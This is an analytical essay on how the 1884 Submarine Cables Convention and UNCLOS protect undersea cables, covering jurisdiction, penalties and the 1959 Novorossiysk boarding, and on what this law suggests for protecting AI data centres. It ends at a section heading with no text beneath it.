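# What the International Law of Submarine Cable Protection Suggests for Protecting AI Compute

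## Why compare undersea cables with AI data centres?

Submarine telecommunications cables are fibre-optic lines on the seabed that carry nearly all data between continents. They have their own treaty, the Convention for the Protection of Submarine Telegraph Cables (the 1884 convention), signed in Paris on 14 March 1884 and in force since 1888. Data centres, the buildings full of computers that store and process the data at either end, have no such treaty. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck three data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business.

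*The world's internet infrastructure is under threat* (Inverarity, June 2026) argues that data centres and seabed cables both need an international legal framework to safeguard them. Cables already have part of one, and the main reason for the comparison is the long record of what happened when people tried to use it. Cables and data centres are also physically linked. AI compute, meaning the chips, buildings, power and networks that developers use to train and run AI models, is of little use to anyone who cannot reach it. *Deterring Cable Sabotage in the AI Era* (Frazier, 2026) quotes a Meta executive who said that data centres without undersea cables are "really expensive warehouses".

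### How a cable system works

Lasers at one end of a cable send pulses of light down glass fibres about as thick as a human hair, and receivers at the other end detect them. Layers of plastic, copper and sometimes steel wire protect the fibres, but for most of its route the cable is only about as wide as a garden hose, according to TeleGeography's *Submarine Cable Frequently Asked Questions*. The light fades with distance, so longer cables have amplifiers, called repeaters, in watertight housings roughly every 100 km. In deep water the cable lies on the seabed. Nearer the coast, crews often bury it and add steel armour against anchors and fishing gear.

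An undersea cable comes ashore at a landing station, which traditionally houses the equipment that powers and controls it. *Wading Murky Waters* (Kavanagh, 2023), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes newer systems that keep only the power supply near the beach and put the terminal equipment in a data centre inland. An undersea cable can therefore now end inside a data centre, a kind of building that no treaty covers.

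Undersea cables carry over 99 per cent of intercontinental data traffic, according to the *Report of the Working Groups* (2026) from ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies. Burdette (2026), in *How Many Submarine Cables Are There, Anyway?*, counted 607 cable systems in service in September 2026 and another 102 planned. Satellites cannot replace cables at this scale. TeleGeography cites US government statistics in which satellites account for 0.37 per cent of the country's international capacity.

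Undersea cables break often. UN News (2026) reports 150 to 200 incidents a year, and Kavanagh, citing industry statistics, attributes about 70 per cent of faults to fishing and anchoring. To repair a cable, a specialised ship lifts the damaged ends and splices in a new length. This can cost more than $1 million and typically takes two weeks, or longer if permits or weather cause delays. Most users never notice a break, because operators spread their traffic over several cables. But Tonga had only one international cable when a volcanic eruption cut it in January 2022, and full service to the main island took more than five weeks to return.

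Private companies own most of the undersea cable network. Telecoms carriers used to build cables in consortia, and some still do, but the companies with the largest data centres now invest in them too. *A (Refreshed) List of Content Providers' Submarine Cable Holdings* (Mauldin, 2026) lists over 60 cables in which Google, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon has publicly disclosed an investment, up from 20 in 2017. Internet companies like these are now the largest users of international capacity. So for both cables and data centres, governments would be negotiating over property that mostly belongs to private companies, and often to the same few.

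### What an AI data centre is

A data centre is a building or campus of servers with its own power supply, cooling and network connections. AI sites differ from other data centres in how densely they pack chips and electricity. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites, describes a standard Nvidia rack that holds 72 AI chips and uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times what a rack in an ordinary data centre commonly uses. That power turns into heat, and the equipment that expels it has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it, so a large AI site is hard to hide.

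"Data centre" covers several activities, though, and an attack would do different damage to each. The first is ordinary cloud hosting, in which a company rents out general-purpose computing to banks, shops and governments. The services that faltered in the Gulf in March 2026 (banking apps, payment firms and a taxi platform) were hosted this way. AWS groups its buildings into regions, each with at least three "availability zones" that have their own power, cooling and physical security. AWS's *Availability Zones* explains that the zones of a region are up to about 100 km apart so that a fire or flood does not take out all of them. A customer who runs copies of a service in several zones should survive the loss of one. The spacing gives much less protection against an attacker who can target two or three zones on the same day.

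To train an AI model, thousands of chips work on a single job for weeks or months. They exchange results constantly, so developers like to have them in one place. Epoch AI expected training at single sites to remain the norm for about two years, but granted that this was "far from clear". If an attack interrupts a training run, the developer loses the work done since the last saved copy, and if it destroys the cluster, the developer may be unable to train at that scale until another one is available.

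Location matters very little for inference, which means running a trained model to answer users' requests. Epoch AI estimates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel the 2,500 km from Texas to New York, while a model takes about ten seconds to write a thousand words. Any site with a copy of the model and spare chips can take over the work, much as traffic moves from a broken cable to an intact one.

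A single data centre may serve many users and purposes at once. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) cautions that a site need not serve one training run and that operators can divide it among users. Satellite pictures show a site's chillers, but not whose job is running inside or whether that job is a chatbot, a research experiment or military work. Epoch AI also estimated that the best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

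The largest known site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI and also serves Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Epoch AI puts the capacity of its computing hardware alone at 1,246 megawatts; the city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimated the capital cost at $35.8 billion in August, when the site was smaller, and projected $58 billion for early 2027. Epoch AI based these outside estimates on satellite images, permits and company filings, and reckons that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true values about 80 per cent of the time. Even at the low end of that range, the site would cost far more than a new cable, for which Frazier cites an industry estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars. A cut cable is usually back in service within weeks, while replacing a wrecked AI campus would take closer to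 the one to two years that companies need to build one.

### Zones, flags and the power to act against a ship

Much of cable law depends on where a ship was when it damaged a cable. The main treaty, the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), divides the sea into zones by distance from the coast.

A coastal state is sovereign over its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles (about 22 km) from the coast. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through it, but a ship loses that right if, for example, it tries to interfere with the state's communications systems. The state may also make laws to protect cables there, and passing ships must obey those laws.

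The exclusive economic zone (EEZ) lies beyond the territorial sea and extends out to 200 nautical miles. Article 56 of UNCLOS gives the coastal state rights over the natural resources there, such as fish and oil, but other states keep their freedom to sail through and to lay cables. The high seas begin where the EEZ ends. No state is sovereign there, and Article 137 bars any claim to the deep seabed underneath. According to NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, a state's jurisdiction over vessels diminishes with distance from its shore.

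A ship has the nationality of its flag state, the country where its owner has registered it. On the high seas, Article 92 of UNCLOS gives that state exclusive jurisdiction over the ship, with a few exceptions, and most of this rule also applies in the EEZ. The flag state may have little connection to the people involved, since an owner in one country can register a ship in another and hire a crew from a third.

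Ryngaert's *Jurisdiction* (2019) sets out the usual division of jurisdiction into the power to make law (prescriptive), the power to enforce it (enforcement) and the power to try people under it (adjudicatory). A state can have one of these powers without the others. Suppose a ship registered in state A drags its anchor through a cable 50 nautical miles off the coast of state B. B may well have made cable-breaking a crime, but its coastguard generally cannot board the ship there without A's consent. If the ship then sails into one of B's ports, the police can easily reach the crew, but B's courts have to decide whether they may try foreigners for something done outside B's territory. Judges have recently faced this question in cases from the Baltic Sea.

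Most of this problem does not arise on land. The state where a data centre stands can legislate for it, police it and try whoever breaks in. The three powers are split only when the attacker acts from abroad, with a drone or malicious code. The host state can then make the act a crime, and might try the culprit if it caught one, but it cannot send its police into another country to make the arrest.

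### Three bodies of law, and the crisis that falls between them

The rules so far are peacetime rules. They include UNCLOS, the 1884 convention and each country's ordinary criminal and civil law. They deal mostly with private people and merchant ships, and they depend on investigators, courts and insurers, which all work slowly.

Separate rules determine when a state may use force against another. Article 2(4) of the 1945 UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force between states, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". This leaves a gap, because not every use of force amounts to an armed attack. In its 1986 ruling on Nicaragua's complaint against the United States, the International Court of Justice reserved the term for the gravest uses of force. A state that suffers a lesser use of force may protest, impose sanctions or take other measures short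 of force, but most lawyers would say that it may not respond with force.

Once fighting between states has begun, the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties fight. It binds both sides, whoever started the war. Its central rule for buildings and equipment is that armed forces may attack only military objectives, roughly things that contribute effectively to the enemy's military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. Lawyers judge the choice of targets separately from the decision to go to war, so a bombing raid can be part of an illegal war and still hit a lawful target.

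None of these bodies of law fits a crisis well. By a crisis I mean a period of threats and hostile incidents before anyone admits to fighting. Suppose two states are in a standoff and a cable between one of them and its ally stops working. A cargo ship was nearby and is now missing an anchor. With three or four cable incidents in any normal week, an accident has to be the first explanation. Peacetime law applies, but an investigation may take months and may need the help of the ship's flag state, which could be the rival or a friend of the rival. A right of self-defence would require an armed attack and a known culprit, and even if the culprit is known, cutting a single cable is probably not serious enough to count as an armed attack. The law of armed conflict does not yet apply. If it begins to, the infrastructure may become less protected, because destroying it, which was plainly a crime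 the day before, could now be a lawful act of war.

Data centres face the same problem, though the mix of evidence is different. A failed transformer or corrupted software at a training site could be sabotage or an accident, just like a broken cable. A drone strike is clearly deliberate, though the victim may not know who launched the drone. An agreement meant to hold in a crisis therefore could not simply rely on any of these bodies of law to determine when it applies. It would have to state when it begins to apply and whether it continues to apply once a war has started.

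Some lessons of cable law may carry over to AI data centres, but others depend on facts that are true only of the sea. Some of cable law exists because cables lie where no state is sovereign and the ships above them are under the jurisdiction of distant flag states. Where cable law works, it does so partly because most damage is accidental and because the countries at both ends of a cable usually lose when it breaks. A data centre stands on one state's soil, and a rival may see a clear gain in destroying it, above all if the site trains models that the rival fears. Cables and data centres do share private ownership, mixed civilian and military use, and the difficulty of proving who damaged them. The comparison is useful only if it separates the lessons that carry over from those that don't, and that has to start with what the 1884 convention required.

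## What did the 1884 cable convention require?

By the early 1880s, telegraph cables joined Europe to the Americas and Asia, mostly under waters that no state ruled. Fishing gear and anchors broke them. A government could punish cable-breaking in its own waters, but further out it had authority only over its own ships and citizens, and the ship responsible often belonged to another country. Repairs were difficult too. Burnett (2011), in *The 1884 International Convention for Protection of Submarine Cables Provisions Not in UNCLOS*, quotes Louis Renault, who reported on the treaty negotiations, recalling how fishing boats held up the repair of a North Sea cable that broke in 1881 by refusing to move away.

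Delegates met in 1882 and 1883 to draft a treaty. According to Burnett, a maritime lawyer who advises the cable industry, they included engineers, naval officers and fishers as well as diplomats. Twenty-six states signed the treaty in March 1884. The Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Convention for the Protection of Submarine Telegraph Cables* lists Britain, France, Germany, Russia and the United States among them, along with smaller states such as Uruguay and Serbia. Persia and Ottoman Turkey also signed, and Japan joined a month later.

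Article I applied the convention "outside territorial waters" to any lawfully laid cable that came ashore in the territory of at least one party, so a cable from France to a country that never signed was covered. Inside territorial waters, which most maritime powers then measured at about three nautical miles, each state kept its own law. The convention therefore did not cover attacks on landing stations or other buildings on a state's own soil, which today would include data centres.

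### The offence of breaking a cable

Article II made it a punishable offence to break or injure a cable "wilfully or by culpable negligence" in a way that might interrupt telegraph traffic. Culpable negligence means carelessness serious enough to count as a crime, so a skipper who broke a cable despite taking reasonable care committed no offence. A crew also committed no offence if they broke a cable to save lives or their ship, for example by dropping anchor in a storm to keep off the rocks, provided they had first taken every necessary precaution. Criminal punishment did not prevent the cable's owner from suing for compensation.

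The French original of this article is broader than the American translation, and the difference matters more now than it did in 1884. GovInfo's *Protection of Sub-Marine Cables*, a copy of the US statute book, prints the two side by side. The French covers a break that could have interrupted communications, whether or not it did, while the American version covers only a break "resulting in" interruption. Today a ship can often cut one cable and interrupt almost nobody. That would still be an offence under the French text, which is the official one.

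Cable companies worried that a court might call accidental damage during repairs "wilful" under Article II, because repair crews deliberately raise damaged cables from the seabed, often close to other companies' cables. In a declaration of 1 December 1886, the signatories agreed that criminal liability did not extend to damage that a crew caused accidentally or of necessity while repairing a cable, as long as it had taken all precautions.

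The same 1886 declaration weakened Article IV. As signed in 1884, that article required an owner who damaged another cable while laying or repairing its own to "bear the cost" of mending it. The declaration left each country's courts to decide, under their own law, whether the owner was liable at all. The parties thus withdrew most of a uniform rule on repair costs within three years of agreeing to it, before the convention came into force.

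### Rules for repair ships and fishing crews

Articles V and VI require ships to keep their distance from cable work. When a ship repairing a cable shows the agreed signals, other ships must keep themselves and their nets at least one nautical mile away, though fishing boats have up to 24 hours to comply. In return, the cable ship must finish its work as quickly as possible. Ships must also stay at least a quarter of a nautical mile from buoys that mark a cable during laying or repair. Repair crews depend on these buoys because they tie one broken end to a buoy while they find the other end and splice in a new length, then come back for the first.

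The delegate for British India defended the rule by comparing the sea to the streets of Paris, where he could normally walk as he liked but had to go round workmen who had a street up. Burnett adds that the rule is practical because a cable ship, a fishing boat and a coastguard can all measure one nautical mile on radar. The modern collision regulations, adopted in 1972, require other ships only to "keep out of the way" of a cable ship, without giving a distance. Burnett reports that fishing boats, especially in Asian waters, often come much closer than one nautical mile, and he proposes copying the 1884 distances into the modern rules.

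Article V can still work where a state has written it into its own law. In 2009 a court in Boulogne ruled against eleven French fishermen who had obstructed two cable ships in a concerted effort to make the cable's owners pay them to leave. French law, following Article V, required them to keep their gear a nautical mile from the ships, and the court ordered them to pay damages for several days of delay. Burnett notes that the damages did not make up for the weeks of lost service.

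Article VII requires a cable's owner to compensate a shipowner who can prove the sacrifice of an anchor, a net or other fishing gear to spare the cable. This gives a crew whose net has caught on a cable less reason to save the net by cutting the cable, which would cost someone else far more. The crew should draw up a statement immediately if possible, and the master must make a declaration to the authorities within 24 hours of reaching port. The authorities then pass it to the consul of the cable owner's country. Cable companies still pay such claims, though Burnett describes a simpler procedure in which they print free telephone numbers on charts they give to mariners.

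### Who tries the offender and who gathers the evidence

Article VIII gave jurisdiction to the courts of the ship's flag state. Where that was impossible, each party could try its own citizens under its ordinary criminal law. The state whose cable was broken had no role under the article unless the ship or the accused was its own. Article IX allowed only the state, or someone acting in its name, to prosecute, so a cable company could not prosecute by itself.

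The court was in the flag state, but the evidence was on a ship far out at sea, usually with no witnesses except the crew. Article X therefore let a warship commander from any party demand a merchant or fishing vessel's nationality papers if he had reason to believe it had broken the convention's rules. Whatever flag the vessel flew, he could also draw up a formal statement of the facts, which courts could use as evidence according to their own law. The accused and the witnesses had the right to add explanations in their own language.

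The text of Article X gives no power to arrest the crew, seize the ship or take it into port. It does not mention boarding either, though Burnett reads it as authorising a visit and an investigation on board. Any party's navy could collect the evidence, but only the flag state could act on it. This division of labour was fairly clever for its time, but it allowed the flag state to decline to pursue a good case.

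### From treaty to national law

A treaty does not normally punish individuals by itself, so Article XII obliged the parties to pass, or at least propose to their legislatures, laws that punished violations of Articles II, V and VI by fine, imprisonment or both. The signatories first planned for the convention to take effect on 1 January 1887. In a protocol of July 1887, they moved the date to 1 May 1888, on condition that any government without the necessary laws pass them by then, and they asked France to examine the laws. The US Congress passed its statute on 29 February 1888.

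Britain's Submarine Telegraph Act of August 1885, reprinted in the United Nations' *Other Treaties Relating to Supervision of Vessels on the High Seas*, covered several points that the convention did not settle. It gave the officers of foreign warships the Article X powers under British law, and anyone who obstructed one of them faced a fine of up to £50 or two months in prison. It made an officer's written statement admissible in British courts as initial proof of the facts in it. It also held the master responsible for the ship until evidence showed that someone else had been in charge, so prosecutors did not have to establish who had been steering. A cable ship that wilfully prolonged its work and held up fishing also committed an offence.

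The two statutes set these maximum penalties for breaking a cable:

| | Wilful damage | Culpable negligence |
|---|---|---|
| British Act of 1885 | Five years' penal servitude, or two years' imprisonment; a fine instead or as well | Three months' imprisonment, a £100 fine, or both |
| US statute of 1888 | Two years' imprisonment, a $5,000 fine, or both | Three months' imprisonment, a $500 fine, or both |

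The American figures are still in the U.S. Code, in *Submarine cables; willful injury to; punishment* (2023) and the companion section on negligence. Burnett put the average cost of a repair at $1 million to $3 million or more, and the cost of a cable ship at $45,000 to $75,000 a day. At those rates, the maximum fine for negligence would pay for ten to sixteen minutes of the ship's time, and the maximum for deliberate damage would pay for less than three hours.

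In Britain, similarly, ISPreview's *Government unveil plan to protect UK subsea fibre internet cables from sabotage* (2026) describes the 1885 Act as weak because it can impose only a £1,000 fine. That is a little overstated, since the Act also allows up to five years in prison for wilful damage. But a prosecutor would have to prove that the crew meant to do it, and a crew can nearly always say that the anchor slipped. In practice, a shipowner is therefore likely to have the fine in mind rather than prison. ISPreview also reports that the British government has acknowledged that updating the Act would take more than a few small changes.

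The fines were not meant to pay for repairs, however. Article II left that to civil claims, which owners can win, as the Boulogne judgment shows. The fines could have deterred damage, but a penalty of this size matters little to a commercial ship. The convention fixed no minimum and gave the parties no procedure for revising the sums, so each legislature had to set the amounts and keep them up to date.

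### The boarding of the Novorossiysk

When Burnett wrote in 2011, there was one recorded case of a navy using Article X. Between 21 and 25 February 1959, five transatlantic cables broke in twelve places off Newfoundland. The American company AT&T sent out an aircraft, whose crew saw a Soviet trawler, the Novorossiysk, close to the breaks and dropped a note on its deck telling the fishermen to stop trawling there.

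The breaks alarmed governments because an attack on the transatlantic cables was one of the signs of an imminent Soviet war that the United States, Britain and Canada had agreed to warn one another about. *Tough Break*, by the historian Sayle, describes the episode using recently released Canadian government files. The CIA alerted Ottawa and London, but within a couple of days it concluded that war was not imminent. It would have judged differently if the Soviets had also started jamming the radio circuits that could replace the cables. It did not rule out that the trawler had broken the cables on purpose.

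On the day of the first alert, the head of the US Navy ordered a warship, the USS Roy O. Hale, to stop the trawler and board it. Canada's ambassador told the State Department that a boarding would be "inappropriate and unwise", and Canada's top naval officer in Washington asked the Americans to rescind the order. The acting US secretary of state replied that the 1884 convention gave the United States the right to board, and that it would use that right. Canada's prime minister, John Diefenbaker, then had the Canadian destroyers turn back instead of meeting the Americans as planned.

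On 26 February five unarmed men from the Hale boarded the trawler about 120 miles from the coast and spoke to the crew in French. The Soviet Union had taken over tsarist Russia's obligations under the convention, so both sides were bound by it. Burnett describes the 70-minute visit. The ship's papers were in order. Its logs put it over each cable at about the time that cable broke. Its gear was long enough to reach the seabed, its catch consisted of bottom-dwelling fish, and some of its trawling cable had snapped as if under sudden strain. The boarding officer recorded the visit in the trawler's log, much as Article X provides. When a repair ship later raised the damaged cables, they showed that someone had cut them to free nets. Article VII was meant to discourage this by offering compensation for lost nets, but evidently that was not enough, or perhaps the crew did not know about it.

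Moscow protested six days after the boarding. Time's 1959 news report *Strong Presumption* describes the exchange, in which the Soviets called the charge a "fabrication" and the Americans replied that there was a "strong presumption" that the trawler had cut the cables. The matter seems to have ended there, and neither Burnett nor Sayle mentions a prosecution. Under Article VIII, jurisdiction over the crew belonged to the Soviet courts, and the Soviet government had already denied that the crew had done anything.

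The boarding served the purpose of Article X by producing, in little more than an hour, evidence that pointed strongly to a fishing accident. According to Sayle, the American and Canadian agencies worked from the same facts and agreed on what had probably happened, but their governments still disagreed about how to respond. Ottawa thought a boarding needlessly provocative and called in a Soviet diplomat to complain about the trawler's negligence, while Washington wanted to react "promptly and firmly". A procedure for establishing the facts would also be valuable in a crisis over data centres, but the 1959 case suggests that even an ally can see its use as an escalation.

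Boardings of this kind stayed rare. A warship has to reach the suspect before it leaves the area, and in most cases there is nothing sinister to find. A boarding produces only a report, and only the flag state can use it to bring a trial. Modern law of the sea also lets a warship stop a foreign vessel on the high seas only with the flag state's consent or for piracy and a few other reasons, which do not include breaking cables. Burnett argues that parties to the 1884 convention gave that consent in advance, but this helps only if the suspect's flag state is a party. Some press reports described the Danish navy's operation around the Chinese cargo ship Yi Peng 3 in the Baltic in November 2024 as the second use of the convention, but China is not a party, so it is hard to see how Article X could have applied.

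### Reach and limits

The convention gave states with very different legal systems a common definition of a crime, and it gave repair and fishing crews rules they could follow without legal advice. The industry has followed those rules more faithfully than governments have. Burnett says that cable companies worldwide almost universally meet the convention's obligations. Compliance is easier because the rules suit accidents, which are the usual problem. The International Law Association's *Submarine Cables and Pipelines Under International Law* (2026) observes that only a few incidents have been publicly confirmed as intentional. The convention gives fishermen a reason to cooperate by entitling them to compensation for their nets, but it can deter saboteurs only through provisions that depend on their flag states.

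The convention's most obvious weakness is its small membership. The Centre for International Law's *1884 Convention for the Protection of Submarine Telegraph Cables* counted 36 parties in July 2024, while Burnett gave 41 in 2011. Part of the difference may come from how each count treats countries that no longer exist. The UK Parliament's *Declaration of the Plenipotentiaries of the Signatory Governments of the Convention*, a treaty record, still lists Austria-Hungary and Yugoslavia. By either count, most states are not parties. Burnett names Australia and Japan as the only parties in the Asian region, and explains that many of today's Asian and African states were not independent in 1884. Later law of the sea treaties took over much of the convention's content, so joining it may have seemed pointless.

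The International Law Association holds that customary law, the unwritten law that binds all states, prohibits even states outside the convention from damaging submarine cables. But that prohibition does not give anyone the right to inspect a foreign trawler. Burnett points out that the convention's parties account for only a small part of the world's merchant and fishing fleets, so a warship cannot rely on Article X when dealing with most ships at sea.

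The convention also set up no secretariat, register of incidents or court for disputes between parties, so nobody was responsible for asking a flag state why it had not prosecuted, or a legislature why its fine had stayed at $500. France received notices from states that wanted to join, and examined their laws before the convention took effect. Article XIII required the parties to send each other any new laws on the subject. Governments met again in London in 1913 to discuss further protection. A year later many of them were at war, and Article XV left belligerents free to act, as Britain had put it on signing, "as if the Convention did not exist".

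## What did the UN law of the sea convention add, and what did it leave out?

UNCLOS, which most countries have joined, contains three rules from the 1884 convention. According to Tara Davenport's *Intentional Damage to Submarine Cable Systems by States*, the International Law Commission, a body of lawyers that drafts treaties for the UN, included them in its articles on the law of the sea in the mid-1950s because it considered them essential principles. Governments then adopted them in the 1958 Convention on the High Seas and again in UNCLOS in 1982. Burnett writes that the crime of breaking a cable became Article 113 of UNCLOS, the rule on damaging someone else's cable during repairs became Article 114, and compensation for sacrificed anchors and nets became Article 115.

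UNCLOS extended the rules to many more states. Davenport counts 169 parties, including the European Union, more than four times as many as the 1884 convention has. The United States has not joined, but its navy treats the freedom to lay cables as customary law that binds every state. The 1884 convention remains in force because Article 311 of UNCLOS leaves its parties' other compatible agreements intact.

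### The freedom to lay cables

Article 87 lists laying cables among the freedoms of the high seas, as the 1958 convention did, and Article 112 gives every state the right to lay them on the deep seabed. Article 79 extends that right to the continental shelf, the seabed off a coast out to at least 200 nautical miles. Only the coastal state may exploit the shelf's oil, gas and minerals, but it may not impede a cable except through "reasonable measures" to explore the shelf and use its resources. It can insist on approving a pipeline's route, but not a cable's. Anyone who lays a new cable must have due regard to existing ones and not make them harder to repair.

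In 1958 the high seas began where the territorial sea ended. UNCLOS then created the EEZ, and on a literal reading a rule about cables "beneath the high seas" would have applied only beyond 200 nautical miles from shore. Article 58 prevents this by extending Articles 88 to 115, which include the cable protection rules, to the EEZ as far as they are compatible with the coastal state's rights. It also gives other states the freedom to lay and operate cables there. Without Article 58, the cable rules would not apply in the Baltic, which consists entirely of territorial seas and EEZs.

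### Crimes, repair costs and lost anchors

Article 113 requires every state to make it a punishable offence to break a cable "willfully or through culpable negligence" in a way that could interrupt communications. It also covers pipelines and high-voltage power cables, and it keeps the 1884 exception for crews who acted to save their lives or their ship.

The 1958 and 1982 versions of the offence, both reprinted in the Centre for International Law's *CIL Selected Documents on Submarine Cables* (2011), are nearly identical, but UNCLOS added a sentence extending it to conduct "calculated or likely to result in" a break. A crew that drags an anchor towards a cable and misses it can therefore be guilty, which gives a state with jurisdiction a reason to act before the damage happens.

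Article 114 again required an owner who breaks another cable while laying or repairing its own to pay for the repair, a rule the parties to the 1884 convention had given up in 1886. Article 115 kept the compensation for lost anchors and nets, provided the shipowner had taken reasonable precautions beforehand.

However, the drafters dropped the 1884 clause that preserved a cable owner's right to sue whoever broke the cable. Article 304 leaves liability to other rules of international law, so such suits remain possible under national law. Oddly, UNCLOS itself still requires a cable owner to pay a fisherman for a net but has no rule requiring a fisherman to pay for a cable.

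### What a coastal state can do

In its territorial sea, a coastal state can do nearly everything it can do on land. It may arrest a merchant ship that damages a cable and try the crew. Under Article 111, it may also chase the ship out to sea, as long as the pursuit starts inside its waters and does not stop. The right of hot pursuit ends when the ship enters the territorial sea of its own state or a third state.

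Davenport notes some exceptions. If a warship breaks the coastal state's rules, the coastal state can only require it to leave, though the flag state is responsible for the damage. A ship loses its right of passage if it interferes with the coastal state's communications systems, but it is unclear whether those systems include a cable that crosses the territorial sea without landing. No article requires a coastal state to make cable-breaking a crime in its own waters, since Article 113 applies only further out.

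Beyond 12 nautical miles, the coastal state has powers only over particular subjects. These include jurisdiction over cables that serve its own offshore platforms and some powers against pollution from ships. Hartmann concludes in *When sabotage becomes piracy* that the pollution powers would rarely help protect data cables, because a severed data cable leaks nothing. A coastal state therefore has a better legal claim to act against a ship that ruptures a gas pipeline than against one that cuts its internet cables.

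### Where the rules stop

Article 113 requires each state to punish cable damage only when it is caused by ships that fly its flag or people under its jurisdiction. The state with jurisdiction is rarely the one that loses its connection. During negotiations for the 1884 convention, the United States proposed treating attacks on cables like piracy, so that any state could arrest and prosecute the offenders. Davenport reports that most states rejected the idea, and the drafters of 1958 and 1982 kept the narrower rule. This rule works badly when the flag state has no interest in the case, and many ships fly the flags of states that exercise little control over them.

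Even the duty to legislate is weak, because Article 113 sets no minimum penalty or deadline and does not require states to report what they have done. *Submarine Infrastructures and the International Legal Framework* (Halog, Margat and Stadermann) cites a recurring complaint among scholars that most states have implemented it poorly. Germany has no specific offence of breaking a submarine cable, so its prosecutors would have to rely on general crimes such as damage to property or interference with telecommunications, which have strict conditions of their own. Austria's cable law dates from 1888, as does the American one, and Article 113 does not require either country to update it.

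Article 110 creates the gap that affects navies most. It lets a warship board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas only if there is reasonable ground to suspect that the ship is engaged in piracy, slave trading or unauthorised broadcasting, has no nationality, or actually has the warship's nationality. Cable damage is not a ground for boarding. The drafters did add two grounds to the 1958 list, lack of nationality and unauthorised broadcasting, which meant pirate radio stations transmitting from ships off the coast.

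The treatment of pirate radio shows what the drafters could have done for cables. Article 109 of the United Nations convention allows prosecution by the flag state, the broadcaster's own state, any state where people can receive the transmissions, and any state whose authorised radio suffers interference. Any of these states may also arrest the offenders at sea. The drafters gave jurisdiction to states harmed by radio interference but not to states harmed by a broken cable, probably because pirate radio was troubling governments at the time and cable sabotage was not.

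UNCLOS also has no equivalent of the power in Article X of the 1884 convention, which the American navy used against the Novorossiysk. Davenport thinks this power arguably survives between parties to the 1884 convention, because Article 110 of UNCLOS makes an exception for "powers conferred by treaty."

### One broken cable and four countries

Suppose that a merchant ship flagged in state A breaks a cable in B's EEZ. The cable lands in C and belongs to a company in D. Suppose also that A is not a party to the 1884 convention. The position under UNCLOS is roughly this:

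| | Board the ship at sea | Investigate | Prosecute the crew | Sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A**, the flag state | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has passed the law that Article 113 requires | Has no loss to claim for, and may itself face a claim |
| **B**, whose EEZ it is | Only with A's consent | Can track the ship, and question the crew if they enter its port | Disputed | Only for a loss of its own, such as damage to its seabed resources |
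| **C**, where the cable lands | Only with A's consent | Can collect records at the landing station, but needs help to reach the ship | Disputed | Possibly, against A, if A broke a duty under international law |
| **D**, the owner's state | Only with A's consent | Can collect the company's records and ship-tracking data | Only if the crew are its citizens | The company can sue the shipowner; D may be able to take up the company's claim against A |

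If the crew come from a fifth state, that state may prosecute them as well. Whether B and C may prosecute depends on how courts read Article 97, which allows only the flag state and the accused's own state to bring criminal proceedings over an "incident of navigation".

All four countries hold evidence, but only A has the power to act at sea. B may have watched the ship slow down, C's landing station has a record of when the signal failed, and the company in D knows where the cable ran. B, C and D can pass this evidence to A. Halog and colleagues point out that Article 94(6) then obliges A to investigate, but they consider this weak oversight because the complaining states cannot arrest anyone in the meantime. If A ignores them, they can only bring a claim against A for neglecting its duties.

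### When a government orders the damage

The legal position is worse if A sent the ship. Article 113 requires states to punish individuals, and Davenport observes that UNCLOS does not explicitly forbid states from cutting cables themselves. Halog and colleagues examine a case in which a government secretly hires a private crew. In that case, only that government or the crew's home state has a clear right to prosecute the crew.

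Davenport argues that UNCLOS should nevertheless be read as forbidding such damage. Every state has the freedom to lay cables, which would mean little if other states were free to cut them. The treaty's preamble also refers to facilitating international communication. And since the 1884 convention expressly left belligerents free to act in wartime, it is reasonable to infer that states may not attack cables in peacetime. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, found a similar prohibition in customary law, but Davenport doubts that its experts had examined enough state practice to prove it. The International Law Association, where Davenport is rapporteur of the cable committee, stated the customary prohibition in 2026 without those doubts. It is now fairly easy to defend the existence of a ban, but harder to use it.

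A claim against a state depends on the law of state responsibility, the rules under which a state must answer for a breach of international law and make good the harm. The claimant first has to show which ship broke the cable, which can be difficult because ships can switch off their tracking signals and submarines do not send any. It then has to connect that ship to a government, which is easy for a warship. For a merchant ship, neither registration nor state ownership of the company is enough. The claimant generally has to prove that the crew acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, unless the state later adopts the act as its own. The International Law Association mentions another route, in which a flag state is responsible because it failed to exercise due diligence to prevent the damage. That route does not require proof that the state directed the crew, so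 it may be more useful against a flag state that repeatedly ignores such damage.

It can also be unclear which state has the right to complain. Cables have no registered nationality as ships do, and Davenport cites 2020 figures showing that international consortia owned about a third of cable systems. The landing state has a good case because it loses the service. A state that owns the cable also has a good case. A private owner's home state might take up its company's claim, but it has no obligation to, and it may be unable to if foreigners control the company and run it from abroad. The state whose EEZ the cable crosses would need to show some harm of its own.

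An injured state may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break its obligations to the other state, such as suspending a treaty benefit. These must be proportionate and may not involve force. Whether the sabotage itself was a use of force is a separate question. The injured state can also bring the other state before a binding tribunal, as UNCLOS is one of the few treaties that allow this without the other state's consent to the particular case. The claimant would have to present the case as a dispute about UNCLOS, which doesn't expressly ban such sabotage, but Davenport notes that tribunals have interpreted this requirement generously.

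Article 298(1)(b) allows a state to exclude disputes over military activities from binding settlement, which closes that route in many of the cases that matter most. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's list, *Declarations made by States Parties under article 298*, includes such exclusions by Russia, China, France, Canada and South Korea. The exclusion also binds the state that makes it, so Canada could not use these procedures to sue another party over a military attack on a cable without that party's consent. A government that denies any part in the damage would find the exclusion awkward to invoke, since it would have to call the ship's conduct a military activity. It could rely instead on the difficulty of proving who gave the order.

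### Proposed ways round the gaps

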